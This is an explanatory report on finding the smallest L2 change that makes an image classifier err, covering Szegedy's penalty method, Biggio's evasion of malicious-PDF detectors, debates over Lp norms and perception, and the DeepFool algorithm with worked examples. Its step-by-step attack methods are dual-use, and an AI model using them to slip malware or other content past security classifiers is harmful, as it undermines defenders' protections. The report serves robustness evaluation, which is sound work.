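# Finding the smallest L2 change that fools a classifier: Carlini and Wagner's attack, its predecessors and its successors

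## Adversarial examples and the smallest change that causes an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a neural network labels "whale" and an altered copy that looks the same to a person but that the network labels "turtle". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes making such inputs as an evasion attack, meaning an attack on a model that has already been trained.

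Any classifier will change its answer if the input changes enough, such as when a photo of a turtle replaces a photo of a whale. This report covers the search for the smallest change that alters the answer, measured by Euclidean (L2) distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at a given input as the size of that change. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem for deep networks in 2013. Faster and more accurate algorithms followed, and researchers later used the same search to explain a model's individual decisions.

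Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack, which searches for errors directly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### From pixels to a decision

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels is a list of hw brightness values, each between 0 and 1, and a colour picture has three times as many. The network turns these n values, written x, into one raw score per class. The field calls the scores logits; write Zᵢ(x) for the logit of class i. A last step, softmax, converts the m logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities:

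pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Zₘ))

Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts the most probable class. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit, and an attack can work on the logits alone.

The quantity to watch is the margin: the logit of the correct class, k, minus the largest of the other logits.

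g(x) = Zₖ(x) − max over j ≠ k of Zⱼ(x)

In the example just given, the margin is 2 if the first class is correct. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. When the margin is zero, the correct class ties with another for the top score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top score.

Training a network involves computing how a small change to each parameter would affect its error. An attack uses the same calculus but holds the parameters fixed and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the margin. These n slopes form the gradient with respect to the input, ∇g(x). It points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the margin fastest. Computing the logits takes one forward pass through the network, and computing the gradient takes a backward pass as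 well. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each pass as one query and measures an attack's computation in queries.

Computing that gradient exactly requires the network's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read them, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming white-box access based on an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The person measuring a model's robustness also usually has the model itself.

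Attacks also differ in the error they aim for. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce one class chosen beforehand. Sometimes the attacker wants an error in only one direction. A virus writer, for example, wants malware to be classified as harmless software, not the reverse. The smallest untargeted change is the smallest targeted change across all wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore regard an untargeted attack as a more efficient and often less accurate way of running every targeted attack and keeping the closest result.

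### Measuring the size of a change

Call the change δ, so that the altered input is x + δ. Four measures of its size are in common use, and they disagree. Here is each one applied to the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0):

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the coordinates that change | 2 |
| L1 | add up the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | add up the squared changes, take the square root | 0.5 |
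| L∞ | take the largest absolute change | 0.4 |

The L2 norm, written ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line distance. Carlini and Wagner call it "root-mean-square" distance, which can mislead because their formula sums the squares without averaging them. The two differ by a factor of √n, where n is the number of values in the image. For a 28-by-28 grayscale image, that factor is 28.

Changing all 784 pixels of an image that size by 0.02 gives an L2 norm of 0.56, and so does changing a single pixel by 0.56. The two changes differ in L∞ norm (0.02 against 0.56) and in L0 norm (784 against 1). A claim that a model is robust therefore means little without a stated norm, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both the norm and the permitted radius in the specification of robustness. Carlini and colleagues spell out the assumption behind all of these measures, which is that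 a change that is small by the chosen measure does not alter what the picture shows. None of the norms matches human perception perfectly.

### The problem, and a case with an exact answer

With the L2 norm, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂
subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0
and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first constraint requires the model to misclassify x + δ. The second, the box constraint, keeps every pixel within its legal range, so that x + δ is still an image. For a targeted attack on class t, the first constraint instead requires Zₜ(x + δ) to be at least as large as the logit of every other class. If the model already gets x wrong, the solution to the untargeted problem is δ = 0.

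Definitions differ in small ways. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, require the margin to be strictly negative. Read literally, this leaves the problem without a smallest solution, because any point past the boundary can be moved slightly closer to it. Counting a tie as a success fixes this without measurably changing the distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require a change in the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct, which makes a difference only for inputs the model already gets wrong.

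For a linear classifier one can solve the problem with pen and paper. Take two classes and two input features, with the margin

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4

For example, if the first of two classes is correct and has the logit 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4, and the second class always has the logit 0, the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4. At the input (0.8, 0.9), the margin is 2.4 + 3.6 − 4 = 2, and softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88.

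Write the margin as g(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = −4. Adding δ to the input changes the margin by exactly w·δ:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ

To reach the boundary, w·δ has to come down to −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ can never be lower than −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it gets that low only when δ points exactly opposite to w. So ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ must be at least g(x), which gives the smallest possible length and the one change that attains it:

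‖δ‖₂ = g(x) / ‖w‖₂
δ = −(g(x) / ‖w‖₂²) w

Here ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away. The change is −(2/25)(3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32), which moves the input to (0.56, 0.58), where the margin is 1.68 + 2.32 − 4 = 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same formula and explain it geometrically, since the boundary is a straight line perpendicular to w and the shortest path from a point to a line is perpendicular to that line.

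The box constraint did not affect this result, because (0.56, 0.58) is inside the unit square, but it can matter for other starting points. The same classifier assigns (0.95, 0) to the second class, with 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 = −1.15. The formula puts the nearest boundary point 0.23 away, at (1.088, 0.184), but no pixel value can exceed 1. The nearest valid point on the boundary is (1, 0.25), about 0.255 away. An attack that ignored the box would therefore underestimate the distance.

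The smallest change also depends on the norm. For the earlier point (0.8, 0.9), the smallest L1 change lowers x₂, the feature with the larger weight, by 0.5 and leaves x₁ alone. The smallest L∞ change lowers both features by 2/7, or about 0.286. Both changes reach the boundary, but their L2 lengths, 0.5 and about 0.404, are greater than the minimum of 0.4.

### Why a neural network is harder

The derivation relied on w being the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient ∇g(x) takes the place of w, and it changes from one input to the next. We can use the gradient at x to find where the boundary would be if the network were linear, but because it isn't, no closed-form formula gives the nearest point on the actual boundary.

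A second difficulty for an iterative search is that the inputs a network gets wrong do not form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The inputs that the linear classifier above assigns to the second class fill a half-plane, which is convex. Finding the point nearest to x in a convex region is easy, because if no small move within the region gets closer to x, the search has already found the nearest point. A network's boundary might instead bulge towards x in two places, coming within 0.5 on one side and within 0.3 on the other. A search that follows the gradient to the first bulge stops at 0.5, because every small move along the boundary increases the distance. Pintor and colleagues give this non-convexity as the reason the problem may have several locally optimal solutions.

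For many networks, the smallest change could in principle be found by exhaustive search. These networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, and the nearest error within that piece is easy to calculate. But N units allow up to 2ᴺ on–off patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so there is no known algorithm whose worst-case running time stays manageable as the network grows. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report that an exact check of one input could then take a few hours on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough answer, meaning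 a lower bound within a factor of about ln N of the true minimum. Their proof is for the L1 norm, so it does not settle the L2 case.

Attacks instead look for a good solution, with no guarantee that it is the best. If an attack returns a change that satisfies both constraints, the length of that change is an upper bound on the true minimum. Suppose an attack on the linear example returned (0, −0.5), the L1 solution from above. This change causes a tie and has length 0.5, so the true minimum is at most 0.5. We know that the minimum is actually 0.4 only because we have the formula. If an attack returns nothing, we get no bound, because the search may have missed a change that exists.

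A lower bound requires a proof that no error exists within some radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains one way to get such a bound from a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input moves. In the linear example, the margin falls by at most 5 per unit of distance, so a margin of 2 cannot vanish in less than 0.4, and this lower bound equals the true minimum. If we could prove only that the rate is at most 7, the lower bound would be 2/7, or about 0.286. Combined with the attack's upper bound of 0.5, this would place the true value between 0.286 and 0.5. For large networks, the gap between the lower and upper bounds can be wide.

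### Smallest change or fixed budget

A minimum-norm attack searches for the shortest change that succeeds. A fixed-budget attack searches for any successful change no longer than a given size ε. In practice, it tries to minimize the margin within that limit and then checks whether it is negative.

On the linear example, a fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.3 can reduce the margin only from 2 to 0.5, so it fails. With ε = 0.5, it moves the input to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.5, and succeeds. Neither result shows that the threshold is 0.4. A minimum-norm attack that returns 0.4 shows which budgets are large enough for an attack to succeed. A fixed budget is still the natural choice for testing a specific claim, for example that a defence withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5.

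The advantage grows when there are many test inputs. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when changes of size up to ε are allowed. Run a minimum-norm attack once on each input, write down the distance d it finds, and enter 0 for inputs that the model gets wrong from the start. Then, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, set out,

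robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with d > ε) / (number of inputs)

Plotting this against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve, which starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. Drawing the curve takes no further runs of the attack, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each point.

Two imaginary models are each tested on five inputs. The distances are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.4 for model A, and 0, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48 for model B.

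| ε | Robust accuracy, model A | Robust accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.3 model B looks better, and at 0.5 model A does. Scionis and colleagues give this kind of crossing as one of their objections to ranking models at a single ε. Reducing the list to one average does not help much. B is better by median distance (0.44 against 0.4), but A is better by mean distance (0.5 against 0.36), entirely because of the one input at 1.4.

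Each measured distance is only an upper bound on the smallest distance that causes an error, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every ε. The model therefore looks at least as robust as it is, and possibly much more robust. A better attack finds smaller changes and lowers the curve.

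## The first adversarial examples and the choice of L2 distance

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images and, for each one, searched for the closest image that a network would get wrong. They found one for every image they tried, and a person would struggle to tell it from the original.

They attacked three groups of networks. The first group classified 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It included softmax classifiers with no hidden layer, networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The second was AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts colour photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. The third was QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and had learned from about 10 million unlabelled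 YouTube images.

### Trading distance against error

Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version of the minimum-norm problem, with a chosen class t. The constraint on the class is awkward, because a label either changes or doesn't and gives a search nothing to follow in between. So they moved it into the objective. In the form in which Carlini and Wagner restate it, the new problem is:

minimise c‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, t)
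subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log pₜ, which falls towards zero as the target class's probability pₜ approaches 1. The constant c weights the distance penalty against this loss. If c is too large, the search stays near x and never reaches the target class. If c is too small, the search reaches the target class but changes x more than necessary. An outer search therefore tries a series of values for c.

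The linear classifier from the previous section shows how this works. At the input (0.8, 0.9), its margin is 2 and the boundary is 0.4 away. If the second class is the target, the loss equals log(1 + exp(margin)). For any c the best change points straight at the boundary, so only its length s is unknown, and the problem shrinks to minimising cs² + log(1 + exp(2 − 5s)). Start with c = 10, which fails, and c = 1, which succeeds, and keep halving the interval between the last failure and the last success:

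| c | Length of the best change | Margin afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.186 | 1.07 | fails |
| 1 | 0.621 | −1.11 | succeeds |
| 5.5 | 0.289 | 0.56 | fails |
| 3.25 | 0.392 | 0.04 | fails |
| 2.125 | 0.477 | −0.38 | succeeds |

The values converge to c = 3.125, where the length is exactly 0.4. Szegedy and colleagues say they search for the minimum c that works, but their printed formula multiplies the distance by c, so the largest c that works gives the adversarial example closest to the original input. "Minimum" would be correct if c multiplied the loss instead.

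Each value of c requires a full minimisation over all the pixels, which they did with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the objective from how the gradient changed over the last few steps. This avoids computing the second derivatives that Newton's method uses, of which there are 784² = 614,656 even for a 28-by-28 image. The box-constrained version also keeps every pixel within its allowed range.

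Szegedy and colleagues note that the penalty method would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex. A network's loss isn't convex, so the inner minimisation can settle in a local minimum. Non-convexity can also make the best change jump, as c varies, from a short one that fails to a long one that succeeds, so that no value of c gives a change that ends on the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner later showed that cross-entropy was also a poor choice of loss.

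### How small the changes were, and how well they transferred

Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm divided by √n. On MNIST, the average distortion ranged from 0.058 (an L2 norm of about 1.6) for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to 0.14 (about 3.9) for a softmax classifier under very heavy regularisation. The softmax classifier was the hardest to fool but also the least accurate, misclassifying about 20% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for the small network.

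For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. On a 224-by-224 colour image (150,528 values), this would be an L2 norm of about 2.5. That is within the MNIST range, although the change per value is roughly a tenth as large. L2 distances on images of different sizes therefore can't be compared directly.

Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right.

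They then fed the altered images to networks that had played no part in the search. Images made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in the 100-unit network, and images made for the 100-unit network caused 6.6% errors in the larger one. To see whether the shared training data explained this, they split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second half, and made adversarial images for the first network:

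| Change added to the images | Errors, different network, same half | Errors, network trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, distortion 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same adversarial changes, stretched to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not just a product of overfitting to one model or one training set. The table also shows that minimising the distance makes a change less likely to fool a second network, because the change only just crosses the first network's boundary and the second's usually lies a little further on. When the two networks had the same training data, making the change about 60% larger fooled both in most cases.

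### An attack with a different aim

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they had first presented earlier in 2013, also used gradients to change the input of a trained classifier. They worked in computer security, where the classifier might be a spam filter or a malware detector. Their score g(x) is positive for malicious inputs, and their attacker solves

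minimise g(x)
subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where x₀ is the original input and d is some distance. This is a fixed-budget attack. Biggio and colleagues considered stopping just past the boundary and rejected the idea, because a defender could thwart such an attack by slightly shifting the decision threshold. They preferred an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later survey of the field, keeps this aim and extends it from two classes to many.

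Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, found another way to exploit an attack that stops at the boundary. They took the cross-entropy loss for the class the network predicts and measured the length of its gradient with respect to the input. In the linear example this length is 5(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class, so it rises from 0.6 at the original input (p = 0.88) to 2.5 at the boundary (p = 0.5). A detector that combined this signal with the pixels separated adversarial from clean images with an AUC above 0.98 for most of the attacks they tried (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). L∞ attacks, which tend to end further past the boundary, were not as clearly visible in the gradient.

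Biggio and colleagues use plain gradient descent, though they list L-BFGS among the alternatives. Their algorithm takes a small step against the gradient, moves the point back if it has left the permitted region, and stops when the objective stops improving. An optional "mimicry" term rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples, since a classifier's score means little in regions without training data. They demonstrated the attack with and without this term on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the term, the classifier classified the altered 3 as a 7 although it hardly looked like one, while adding the term produced an image that looked like a mixture of the two digits.

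Their main test was on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files from keyword counts. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't easily remove them without breaking the file, so they only let the attack raise the counts. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. The attack succeeded much less often against neural networks, which Biggio and colleagues traced to flat regions of the score, where the gradient is close to zero and the descent stalls. Adding the mimicry term helped the attack evade the neural networks much more often.

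They used the L1 norm here because it equals the number of added keywords. They argue that the distance should depend on the application and reflect how much effort the changes require from the attacker. Changing a pixel takes no comparable effort, so the choice of norm for images needs a different justification.

### What L2 had in its favour

L2 suited Szegedy and colleagues' method well, though they didn't argue for it. The squared L2 norm is smooth, with gradient 2δ everywhere, and L-BFGS needs smoothly changing gradients to estimate curvature. The L1 norm has a kink wherever a coordinate of δ is zero. The gradient of the L∞ norm involves only the largest coordinate, and L0 is flat except where it jumps. Even the unsquared L2 norm has a kink at δ = 0, where a search naturally starts. In the linear example, using the unsquared norm in the objective keeps the solution at δ = 0 for any c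 above about 4.4.

Squaring also means that changing a pixel by 0.01 adds only a hundredth of the penalty of changing it by 0.1, so minimising the distance tends to spread small changes over many pixels. Carlini and Wagner mention this property when they introduce the metric. In a photograph, the result is usually faint, spread-out noise, which made the first examples striking.

L2 also simplifies the geometry, because the shortest path to a flat boundary runs directly against the gradient, as in the linear example. L2 lengths are easy to bound through a network, too. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix can stretch a change by at most a factor of the matrix's largest singular value, and ReLU units never lengthen it. Szegedy and colleagues computed these factors for AlexNet. The first layer can stretch a change by up to 2.75 times, and the factors for all eight layers multiply to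 several hundred thousand. They noted that a small product would rule out nearby errors, but a large one doesn't prove that any exist.

Carlini and Wagner name this paper as the source of the L2 metric. They don't judge which metric is best, and they leave building a better one to future work. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also trace the Euclidean distance to the same paper and argue that using another metric, as researchers did for counterfactual explanations, doesn't fundamentally change the method.

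### Does a small L2 distance mean a similar picture?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) made the most direct case against these measures in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. The Lp norms are the family (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives L1 for p = 1, L2 for p = 2, and approaches L∞ as p grows; L0 is included only by convention. Sharif and colleagues asked whether a small Lp distance between two pictures is necessary or sufficient for them to look alike.

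Earlier work had already shown that two images can look alike without a small L2 distance between them. Shifting and rotating a small photo slightly leaves it looking much the same but changes almost every pixel. Sharif and colleagues measured two such pairs of 32-by-32 colour images, in which the altered image fooled a network, and found L2 distances of at least 15.83, out of a possible maximum of 55.43.

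To test sufficiency, they ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with a total of 399 participants. Asking people how similar two images are can produce vague answers, so they showed different groups different versions of the same images and asked each group to pick the right label from ten. If the groups disagree about what an image shows, its versions can't look alike.

The L2 study used 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photos of animals and vehicles. One group saw the originals. The other two groups saw versions that fooled a network and lay at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals. For one of these groups, the attack started from an image with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. SSIM is a standard measure of perceived image quality with a maximum of 1. For the other group, the attack started from an image at the same distance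 with low SSIM. The L∞ study was similar, with a limit of 0.1. The L0 study used MNIST digits, and one of the researchers edited the misleading versions by hand. These are the shares of correct labels:

| Norm | Original images | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (4–5% of pixels on average) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 (distance 6) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ (0.1) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

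In the L2 study, both altered sets were at a distance of 6 from the originals. People read the first set almost as well as the originals but misread the second 43% of the time, and their average confidence was 4.37 out of 5 for the first set and 2.97 for the second. So that distance doesn't determine whether a picture still shows the same thing.

How much this matters depends on the distance. Sharif and colleagues chose a limit of 6 by experiment because they found no accepted one in the literature, and they attacked a network trained to resist attacks. A distance of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.11 per value, about 17 times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues reported for AlexNet. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people, though it might also stop attacks from fooling the network. They also caution that their result does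 not mean published adversarial examples are visible. The objection therefore applies mainly to large fixed budgets and to the far end of a robustness–perturbation curve. An error that a minimum-norm attack finds at a distance of 0.3 is far below that range.

Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) has a slide headed "Why not to use L2" that shows a real 7 and a real 9 from MNIST only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Szegedy and colleagues needed a larger change, 3.9 on average, to fool their most heavily regularised classifier, so a change of that size may alter the correct label too. Goodfellow objects that under L0, L1 and L2 alike, a digit can be closer to one from another class than to a noisy copy of itself. He preferred L∞ for this reason, but Sharif and colleagues found that people also misread images changed within an L∞ limit.

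### The norm as a stand-in

People who defend norms usually concede most of this. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, say that norm bounds allow reproducible comparisons across attacks and models, and Goodfellow grants that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. These are good reasons to use norms for comparing attacks. If two attacks run on the same model and image, the one that returns the smaller change has solved the stated problem better, however the result looks to a person.

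This answer is weaker when someone wants to know whether a model is safe to use, because an attacker has no reason to keep changes small in the chosen norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts, and argues that any single, easily defined type of change is probably insufficient.

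Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, a perceptual measure, also misjudges similarity in both directions. It gave only 0.36 to a photo of a horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy, but 0.89 to pictures of two different animals. *DASH* (2025) nevertheless limits changes by SSIM instead of a norm, and reports similar results with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, keeps L∞ budgets but also reports SSIM and LPIPS. As the budget grows from 8/255 to 32/255, average SSIM drops from 0.85 to 0.47 and average LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.40. *RAID* still avoids calling even the smallest changes imperceptible, because neither measure is a reliable guide to what a person would notice.

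An L1 or L2 budget limits the total change to an image but sets no separate limit on each pixel value. In recent experiments on L1 attacks, Shirian and colleagues added such a limit while keeping the total budget the same. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, limits of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change typically fell by 80%. Most of these attacks could therefore succeed nearly as often without the few large changes they usually make.

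People can see such differences. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that take both images and text, includes a study in which ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same budget, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from each of the two least visible. That gap is wide for attacks with equal budgets, but the figures only rank the attacks. They aren't detection rates, because every image was adversarial and the number of picks was fixed.

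Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, questioned the habit of using only whole-number norms. They attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets with values of p from 1 to 2, and for each p they limited the size of the change to the level that cut accuracy to a third of normal. They then measured whether the changes were sparse, meaning concentrated in few pixels, and smooth, meaning that they varied gradually across the image. Smoothness levelled off at around p = 1.4, while sparsity fell steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, so L2 changes were much less sparse than changes with p = 1.4 but barely smoother. The best compromise lay between 1.3 and 1.5, nearer the lower end for convolutional networks and usually higher for transformers. Part of the pattern near p = 1 came from a switch between two attack algorithms. They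 did not test human viewers, so it is still unknown whether a change with p = 1.4 is any harder to see than one with p = 2.

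## Stepping to the nearest linear boundary: DeepFool and its successors

For each image, Szegedy and colleagues had to repeat a full minimisation over the pixels for every value of c. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the nearest boundary point without any search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool on that formula. The attack treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats from there.

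### The update

Start with two classes and the margin g. A small change r to the current point xᵢ changes the margin by about ∇g(xᵢ)·r, so the linear version of the network reaches a tie where

g(xᵢ) + ∇g(xᵢ)·r = 0

This is the linear problem from the first section with ∇g(xᵢ) in place of w. Its shortest solution is

rᵢ = −(g(xᵢ) / ‖∇g(xᵢ)‖₂²) ∇g(xᵢ)

and the next point is xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ. With a single input feature, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. An image has thousands of features and only one equation to satisfy, so there are many solutions, and the method finds one of them. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but no step after the first takes account of the distance to the original image.

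With more than two classes, each wrong class j has its own boundary with the predicted class k. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one as

dⱼ = |Zⱼ(xᵢ) − Zₖ(xᵢ)| / ‖∇Zⱼ(xᵢ) − ∇Zₖ(xᵢ)‖₂

and steps to the nearest. This need not be the boundary with the second-highest class. If one class trails by 1 and the gradient difference has length 2, its boundary is about 0.5 away. Another class may trail by 2, but with a gradient difference of length 5 its boundary is only 0.4 away.

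The whole algorithm is:

1. Set x₀ = x and let k be the class the network predicts for x.
2. At the current point xᵢ, compute the gap fⱼ = Zⱼ − Zₖ and the gradient difference wⱼ = ∇Zⱼ − ∇Zₖ for every other class j.
3. Choose the class l with the smallest |fⱼ| / ‖wⱼ‖₂.
4. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (|fₗ| / ‖wₗ‖₂²) wₗ.
5. If the network still predicts k, return to step 2.
6. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

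The iteration often converges to a point on the boundary itself, so the last step, the overshoot, enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

DeepFool has no penalty constant or step size to tune. Rescaling all the logits, even by a factor of 1,000, leaves every step unchanged. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes, because step 2 needs a gradient for each one, so the CleverHans software library lets users limit how many classes the attack considers. Its manual, the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), notes that DeepFool can't run as a targeted attack.

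### A straight boundary and a curved one

On the linear example, DeepFool takes one step, which moves (0.8, 0.9) to (0.56, 0.58), exactly on the boundary. The overshoot then lengthens the change from 0.4 to 0.408 and brings the margin to −0.04.

Now take a margin with a curved boundary:

g(x) = x₂ − 2x₁²

At the input (0.25, 0.625), the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, 1). The first step is −(0.5/2)(−1, 1) = (0.25, −0.25), which leads to the point (0.5, 0.375). The margin there is −0.125, so the model misclassifies it and DeepFool stops. Even before the overshoot, the change has length 0.354.

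The nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), 0.280 away. DeepFool's change is 26% longer than necessary because it went past the boundary and in the wrong direction. Shortening the change until it just reaches the boundary fixes the first error and reduces the length to 0.293. The remaining excess comes from the direction, which DeepFool took from the gradient at the starting point.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and may not converge to the smallest change. They say the changes it found were very small in practice, and they believe these approximate the minimum well.

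### The first experiments

They tested DeepFool on six networks and reported relative distortion, the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the image, averaged over the test images. They compared it with the L-BFGS method and with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. Each cell gives the average relative distortion and the time per image:

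| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 0.11 s | 25%, over 4 s | 100%, 0.02 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11%, 0.05 s | 12%, over 2 s | 39%, 0.01 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 2.4%, over 50 s | 12%, 0.18 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0%, 0.22 s | 3.9%, over 7 s | 13%, 0.05 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27%, 0.51 s | – | 3.5%, 0.05 s |
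| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 0.80 s | – | 4.7%, 0.08 s |

DeepFool found slightly smaller changes than L-BFGS and was at least 30 times faster, typically finishing in fewer than three iterations. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics processor and the others on a 2015 laptop.

The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for each network, the smallest that made it misclassify 90% of the images, so most images received a larger change than they needed. The method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the L∞ norm better than L2. When they measured L∞ distortion instead, DeepFool's advantage on the four smaller networks fell from a factor of 3.5–5 to roughly 2–3.

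They also trained the four smaller networks on adversarial images for five more passes through the data. Training on DeepFool's images raised the measured robustness of the MNIST networks by 50%. Training on images from the fast gradient sign method sometimes lowered robustness, and it raised the Network in Network's ordinary test error from 11.5% to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign method's changes were large enough to alter what some images showed. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's changes also made the training less effective, which supports this explanation. However, they measured the 50% gain with DeepFool, which had also supplied the training images, so the gain might have been smaller if measured with another attack.

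### Why the shortest change is perpendicular to the boundary

The curved example has a simple test for whether the direction is right. Let p be the boundary point nearest to x, and suppose that the boundary is smooth at p and that no pixel of p is at 0 or 1. If the line from x to p met the boundary at a slant, part of p − x would run along the boundary, in some direction u of length 1. Sliding p back by a small distance t would then change the squared distance to x by

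−2t (p − x)·u + (terms of order t²)

For small enough t this is negative, so the slide would bring p closer to x, which contradicts the choice of p as the nearest point. The shortest change therefore has no part that runs along the boundary, so it is perpendicular to the boundary and parallel to the gradient ∇g(p).

In the curved example, the gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (−2, 1), and the shortest change, (0.25, −0.125), is −0.125 times that gradient. DeepFool's change, shortened to end on the boundary, points about 16 degrees away from the shortest change.

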